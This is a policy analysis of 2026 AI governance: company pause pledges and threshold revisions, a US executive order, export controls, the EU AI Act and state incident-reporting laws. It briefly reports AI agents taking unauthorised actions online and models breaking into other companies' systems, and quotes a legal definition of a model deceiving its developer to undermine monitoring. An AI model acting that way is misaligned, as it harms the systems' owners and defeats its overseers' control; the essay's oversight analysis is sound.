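News reports at the end of August 2026 said that Anthropic had temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that AI agents in test environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet, and that OpenAI had already halted training of this kind. The agents' behaviour prompted the pause, rather than a test score. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, but at that threshold the company promises to describe the risks in its reports, not to stop training. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

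The next pause was broader. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

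Anthropic seems to have acted voluntarily. The reason it gave concerns the general pace of progress and does not match any single capability threshold in its policy. Since April 2026, that policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when no rule requires it. This discretion let Anthropic respond to dangers its thresholds missed, but a competitor or a government could not have based plans on it.

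### How the pause commitments changed

Companies took these steps while weakening their commitments to do so. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

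The four companies' own texts support the finding to different degrees, most clearly for Anthropic, which has dropped its original promise to pause even if its rivals do not. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay when it is ahead of its rivals, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

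The new policy did add one constraint. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model mainly because rivals' models pose the same danger, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the decision. If Anthropic also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must explain the comparison with its rivals in a risk report.

For the other three companies, the detailed criticism comes from one of the seven reviewers, although the institute adopted it as a key finding. OpenAI's promise to withhold a High model until it has sufficient safeguards was still in the text that METR quoted in December 2025. The reviewer objects that OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors, which weakens the promise but does not void it. The reviewer thinks Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. That may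 be right for pauses in development, but the company still requires approved safeguards before it releases a model at a critical level. In its earlier framework, Meta plainly promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. By June 2026, the reviewer judged that Meta had also backslid.

The main reason Anthropic gives is that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of both Anthropic and Google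 DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without action from regulators.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, gave a personal defence of the change. He pointed out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

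The argument against one company pausing alone is strongest for a long halt in training, during which rivals would catch up and the company would lose influence. It is weaker for a delayed release. The restriction on Mythos could be useful even if rivals did not stop, because its benefit came from what defenders did with the time. By the day of the announcement, maintainers had already repaired the flaws that Anthropic described publicly.

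Companies can also keep promises that depend on competitors without any of them pausing, for example if each of four companies will pause only when the other three do. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, but warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire. Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also expressed support. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals did not settle what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

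### Triggers that their owner can rewrite

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its published changelog shows what happened to individual thresholds as models improved.

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this trigger to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first described did not justify the safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen if someone defeated the safeguards than if an employee stole the model.

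Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons originally applied to models that could "significantly help" capable attackers. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that, read very literally, this already covered Mythos and many other models, because they made such people more productive in general. It thought this reading missed the real danger and said it would probably revise the policy, which it did on 26 May. The threshold now applies to models that can replace one of the few world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom an attacker would otherwise have to recruit.

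Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated research. It replaced its whole policy two weeks after reporting that it could not easily rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold, then refined the new definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold if the overall pace of AI progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

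Anthropic published a reasonable explanation for each of these changes. People who write a threshold years before any model comes near it will get some of the wording wrong. But several of the revisions came just as models were approaching a threshold, and they made it harder to cross or made the required response less demanding. An outsider reading the changelog cannot easily tell whether a revision corrected a mistake or weakened a commitment. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as the new research threshold in 2024 and the trustees' power, since April 2026, to demand an outside review.

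Existing checks still let a company loosen a threshold that a model is about to cross. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and a third party reviews compliance about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed the policy's procedures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but developers can still rewrite them. A company could make its triggers more credible by applying a loosened threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. It would then have less reason to loosen a threshold that a finished model was about to cross.

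### Promises to notify governments

Few companies have promised to tell a government when a model crosses a threshold, and the firmest promise is no longer in place. In late 2025, a Future of Life Institute review of company commitments found such promises at only two of the leading Western developers. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with appropriate authorities. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

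Anthropic's promise applied as soon as a model needed more protection, whether or not the protection worked. Its wording left unclear whether it applied in May 2025, when the company adopted ASL-3 without having determined that Opus 4 needed it. Google DeepMind's promise applied only if a model at a critical level posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety and sharing information would make frontier AI safer. A government relying on this promise would not hear about a dangerous capability that the company believed it had under control, although such a warning would give defenders time to prepare.

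Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not require the company to notify a government. The nearest equivalent applies to models that could help create novel weapons. For these, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share recommendations for early detection with policymakers. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

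Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published safety framework, told the institute that it had contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour communication procedure for particular risks.

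Anthropic reported continuing discussions with US government officials about Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities, and it gave government organizations access to the model for testing. It did this voluntarily, six weeks after rewriting its policy. Even the old promise had covered only the United States, although Mythos found flaws in software that hospitals, banks and power companies use worldwide.

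## Triggers held by governments, and the power to act on them

The US government began setting up its own trigger on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directs agencies to test AI models for advanced cyber capabilities and invites developers to submit their strongest models before release.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already announced agreements on 5 May to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment (AI Law Wiki, *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026*, 2026). The new order, however, gave the main role to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA).

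### Executive Order 14409 step by step

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the process, which begins with a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director then consults the National Cyber Director and other officials and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no public figure for this threshold, whether in test scores, training compute or money.

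A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to protect critical infrastructure. The order also directs agencies to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

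The order's 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The partner release would normally come first, so the public might wait longer. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that gave the government a single day would be within the limit.

An earlier draft, which Politico published on 22 May, proposed a longer window of 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump was due to sign it later that month but delayed after objections from industry, including the investor David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, calls the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry and describes the rest of the order as much the same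 as the drafts.

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 could matter a good deal to defenders. In the invented example of lead time, they needed 120 days to put a defence in place, so a 90-day window would have covered three-quarters of that time, while a 30-day window covers a quarter. Most defenders would get less help than these fractions suggest, because only the government has the model during the window. The order also creates a clearinghouse, run with industry, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. That work could start while the government has early access.

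The order contains four of the six parts of a rule: a signal, a threshold, a recipient and a clock. It places no duty on developers, who take part voluntarily, and requires no response if a model turns out to be dangerous. A model that crosses the NSA's threshold therefore becomes eligible for early government access, but the order doesn't require anyone to delay or change it.

The scheme is usually called voluntary because section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. However, section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

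### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June the department applied national security export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the order barred the company from letting any foreign national use them, even inside the United States, and DW reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

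The order affected defenders as well as possible attackers. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the NSA had been using the latest version of Mythos. On 26 June the government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach someone barred from using it.

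On the day of the partial release, OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the limited preview.

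Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's acceptance of the request was voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank also sees a stark contradiction with section 3(c), but this legal argument is weak because export controls rest on a separate power. The practical argument is stronger. A company that knows the government can take its product off the market in a day has good reason to accept a request, and OpenAI publicly said it had wanted an open launch. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and its main complaint is that nobody outside the government could check.

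Export controls took effect quickly but suited the problem badly, because they restrict people by nationality and the danger depended on what users did with the model. The department could not block a hostile intelligence service from using Mythos without also blocking hospitals in allied countries and, in practice, American ones. It also acted before the NSA's threshold existed, so developers could not have worked out in advance which capability would lead to a ban.

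### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Three days later officials met a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Under the June order, the framework should set out how the government protects a developer's secrets during a review and how the two sides choose trusted partners. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

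Outsiders know little more than that, and the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The publicly known reviews all came before the framework was finished, so there is no public case by which to judge the final version. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists the reviews of Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and adds Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said in July it had shared with the government before release. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

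The government also cut back an existing source of evidence. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

There is good reason to keep the test questions secret. Publishing them would risk the contamination, accidental or deliberate, that OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. Attackers might also learn something from realistic hacking tasks, and foreign governments could use a list of them to work out which weaknesses the NSA considers most serious.

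Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question, because a developer that knew the exact score might keep a model just below it, for instance by submitting a weaker version. But under a voluntary scheme, a company can avoid review by not taking part, so it gains less from gaming the test than it would under a compulsory scheme. The government could also describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its Critical level, and keep the score and the tasks secret.

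The case for keeping the rest of the framework secret is much weaker. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios only that being unclassified did not mean the government would broadcast it. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that publishing some test details could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes licensing. In September, 28 groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), allows for withholding some portions on security grounds. Hale (2026), in *Federal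 agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, describes a lawsuit against federal agencies.

Developers lose the ability to plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. To set its own alert level, a developer needs to know roughly where the danger level is. It can ask the government about a particular model, but by then it has already spent much of the money and time on developing it.

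Companies outside the meetings are worse off. The coalition warns in its letter that sharing the rules only with the largest developers could entrench those developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fear that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Small laboratories are unlikely to build the first model to cross the threshold, but they may well build a later one, so they would benefit from knowing what the government will ask of them.

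Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any allied governments could become trusted partners. An ally outside that group might not learn of a dangerous model until the model goes on sale, which would leave no time to repair its own systems beforehand. Foreign developers could take part in theory, but Ropes & Gray notes that handing a model to an American intelligence agency could cause problems for them in their home countries.

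The NSA could also raise or lower its secret threshold in response to a particular company without outsiders knowing. Anthropic's changelog at least lets outsiders see when the company loosens a threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set the standard and judge models against it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners.

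These centres already have secure facilities, so they could review the tests without revealing them, and they take no money from the developers. Their reviews would add some time to each assessment. They could catch technical mistakes, but they might do little to reassure people who fear political favouritism, because they would depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

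### What the European Union can require

The European Union has a published procedure and an explicit power to restrict a model. Its AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU. The Commission's power to fine these companies for breaking the Act's rules began on 2 August 2026.

The Commission usually starts by using its power to require a developer to hand over technical documents and anything else needed to check compliance. If this is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk (a danger on the scale of the whole EU), it can evaluate the model itself and demand access, including to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert. Developers of the largest models must also report incidents, which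 can give the office another warning.

The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Under the Act, all of these are requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Courts can review the fine.

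The Act's procedure has most of what the American order lacks: developers must cooperate, the steps are public, and the authority can respond to what it finds. But it may be slow, because the Act sets no overall deadline for getting from a first question to a restriction, and officials may hold a structured dialogue with the developer along the way. The Act also does not require approval before release. The Commission can examine a model if it is concerned, before any harm occurs, but no capability score automatically triggers action.

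The EU has less power over a model that a company is still using internally, because its powers mainly cover models on the European market. An American order can stop a developer from providing a model, as happened in June when European users lost access to Fable 5.

### The White House Accord

The US government chose self-regulation after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its elements as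 safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, and the Accord had no dates until the companies met the task force on 3 December. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that the controls should stop models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways".

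These are deadlines for setting up a system of checks. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. None of the December commitments specifies a finding that would require a company to hold back a model. An auditor might detect problems that staff had missed or played down, but its value depends on how much access the company gives it and on who reads the results.

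Another case from the same week shows how much the government can achieve by request alone. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research in cryptography, where their models had found new weaknesses. Neither the June order nor the Accord would have let the NSA require a pause. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause, although they had restricted access to the findings. The White House did not consider the discoveries an immediate and widespread threat, which may explain why it took no stronger step.

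### Proposals to block a model or make developers wait

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would explicitly let the government block a model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require the outside evaluators who test models to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

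Requiring a court's agreement protects companies from the kind of favouritism that critics feared in June. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem for a policy of acting early. If a judge requires signs of an actual plan, the government will have to wait until most of the lead time has gone. If a judge accepts a test result showing the capability as sufficient evidence of an imminent risk, the requirement is much less strict than it sounds. The government might also have to prove its case with classified test results, and the developer would need some way to challenge them.

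The Center for American Progress prefers the opposite order. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This reduces the risk to the public while the court deliberates, but increases the loss to the developer and its customers if the alarm was false. Acting first makes most sense when a release is irreversible. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, but a company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, as Anthropic did.

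In the November essay that announced Anthropic's pause, Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block risky training, in addition to compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

This waiting period covers a gap in rules that start at release, because a model can speed up AI research while it is still inside the company. It also gives defenders some time to respond without requiring proof that the model is dangerous. In the earlier illustration, a developer deployed a major advance every 180 days, while an adequate response took 195. If the wait postponed the next advance by its full length, the interval would grow to between 240 and 270 days, long enough for defenders to finish. The actual gain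 in time would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

Lawmakers would still have to define "much stronger". Comparing two models is probably easier than estimating harm, but saturated tests make even that difficult. A developer might also divide one large advance into several small ones. Somebody would have to check that staff were not using the new model for research during the wait, and Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies would help. A national law could not bind developers in other countries, so a competitor abroad might use the time to catch up.

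| Arrangement | What starts it | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A developer offers a model that meets the NSA's threshold | Test it for up to 30 days and help choose early users | The developer can decline |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | A judgement about the risk of foreign access | Require a licence, which can take a model offline | Restrictions depend on nationality or destination |
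| EU AI Act | Doubts about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | Demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines | Possibly slow, and weaker before release |
| White House Accord | Dates agreed with six companies | No power to restrict a model | Entirely voluntary |
| Leaked Anthropic bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | Block a model | The government must persuade a court first |
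| Amodei's proposal | A much stronger model is ready to help build the next | Enforce a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and block risky training | Congress would have to pass a law |

### Too much power or too little

Opponents of licensing object to secrecy as well as paperwork. Londoño argues that the secret process conflicts with the rule of law and could become as prescriptive as a licence. If officials can approve or delay a product without giving reasons, people will suspect that approval depends on political standing, whatever the tests found. The Center for American Progress, which supports a restriction power, warns that officials could secretly make one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. Ropes & Gray expects gentler pressure, as a scheme that most large companies join gradually becomes the standard for judging the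 rest.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. This is a reasonable worry about evaluators and audits, which a small company would find harder to afford. It applies less to the waiting period, which would mostly bind the few developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

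Some critics find voluntary review too weak. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told CGTN (2026) that he welcomed the June order, but that the government must be able "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rejected "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks credited it with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

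The events of June weaken the simplest form of both positions. Opponents of licensing cannot keep the government out merely by leaving the blocking power out of a new law, because officials already have export controls and used them without a published standard. Supporters of a stronger power have to account for the effect of those controls on defenders, who went at least two weeks without a tool they had been using to repair software. A statute that named the threshold, limited how long a restriction could last and let defenders keep their access would meet part of each objection. It would not settle how much evidence the government needs before it acts, which is the main disagreement between the leaked bill and its critics.

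The government could make review a condition of its contracts without any new power over private sales. For companies that don't sell to the government, a power to block a model is useful only if officials know the model exists. Under Executive Order 14409, they learn about an unreleased model when its developer chooses to tell them.

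## Reporting thresholds in law: who must report, what and how fast

Reporting laws turn part of that choice into a duty. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's and Illinois's follow on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act also contains reporting rules. Each law has a coverage threshold, which determines who must report, and an event threshold, which determines what they must report. A badly set coverage threshold may leave a company that has a dangerous model with no duty to report. Even a law that covers every leading developer can produce no reports if its event threshold is too high.

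### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer, so a developer's duties can begin before training ends. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" and publish basic facts about each new model. A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

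The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable.

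Developers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This is 20% above California's threshold of 10^26 and 12 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. With half the data, training the same model would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

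SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its original run becomes a frontier model if later training adds more than 10^25. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and SB 53 would not cover it.

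A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate at identifying capable models as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, gives 16 months as a common historical doubling time for algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a capability that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations now would take 6 × 10^25 in 16 months, which is below California's threshold. After about 53 months (16 × log₂ 10), it would take a tenth of the original amount. The law would then miss new models as capable as older ones it covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute.

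The EU rules have a different gap. They apply to models on the European market, and it is less certain how they apply to models still in development or used only internally, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. California's SB 53 covers internal models above its compute threshold. The institute wants California to attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model, so that frontier developers would report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whatever their size. This would cover small models at large companies, but not a new company that matched frontier models without training one above the threshold.

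Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to cover because their developers often cannot see what people do with them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting duties should extend along the supply chain. It also argues that a compute threshold cannot account for agents, whose danger depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. The paper describes an older version of New York's law, but its criticism of compute thresholds also applies to the current version, which still relies on one.

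It may also be unclear who must report an incident involving a modified model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's entire text in May, exempts the original developer when an unaffiliated person modifies its model. That person counts as a frontier developer only if they meet the definition themselves. A start-up that gave a downloaded model a little more training might meet that definition, because the compute total includes the original training run, or might not, because someone else carried out that run.

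Revenue affects enforcement as well as duties. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Under both laws, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue can be fined for failing to. A developer with billions in investment but little revenue could train a model far above the compute threshold and face no such fine.

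New York's law, unlike SB 53, sets up a register, so the state will know which large developers the law covers. These developers must file a statement that identifies their owners and three contacts, and renew it every two years. The state will publish a list of those that have filed.

### What they have to report

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this "results in death or bodily injury"
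- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine its "controls or monitoring", if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

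A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

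The first three events are reportable only if harm has occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. Nor would it have to report an autonomous cyberattack that caused $900 million of damage but no injuries, unless the attack involved deception that met the fourth test. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage.

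Deception is the one event that a developer must report before anyone is hurt. The exception for evaluations is fairly narrow. It covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it would not seem to cover a model that deceived its developer during a test of hacking skill. The requirement that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to apply. The Institute for Law & AI argues that developers cannot judge this with confidence, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same behaviour.

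Short summaries often omit these conditions. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, a comparison of the three state laws, includes deception in its definition but omits the requirement that the deception show increased catastrophic risk. Capitol News Illinois described Illinois's very similar rule as covering any incident that could cause harm. It also gave the property damage threshold as $1 million, but the figure in the bill is $1 billion.

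EU law covers more kinds of harm. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident that leads to a single death meets this definition even if nobody lost control of the model.

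However, EU lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, so a cyberattack that damaged only data might not count. To fill this gap, the Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer that ignored its reading would be taking a risk. It is still unclear whether near misses count.

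### How fast, and to whom

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois held a signing event for its law, SB 315, on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the other two, though its rules on safety frameworks and compulsory audits start a year later than the rest.

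| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same lines as California | Same lines as California | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
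| Event | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
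| Urgent clock | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same | Same | None separate |
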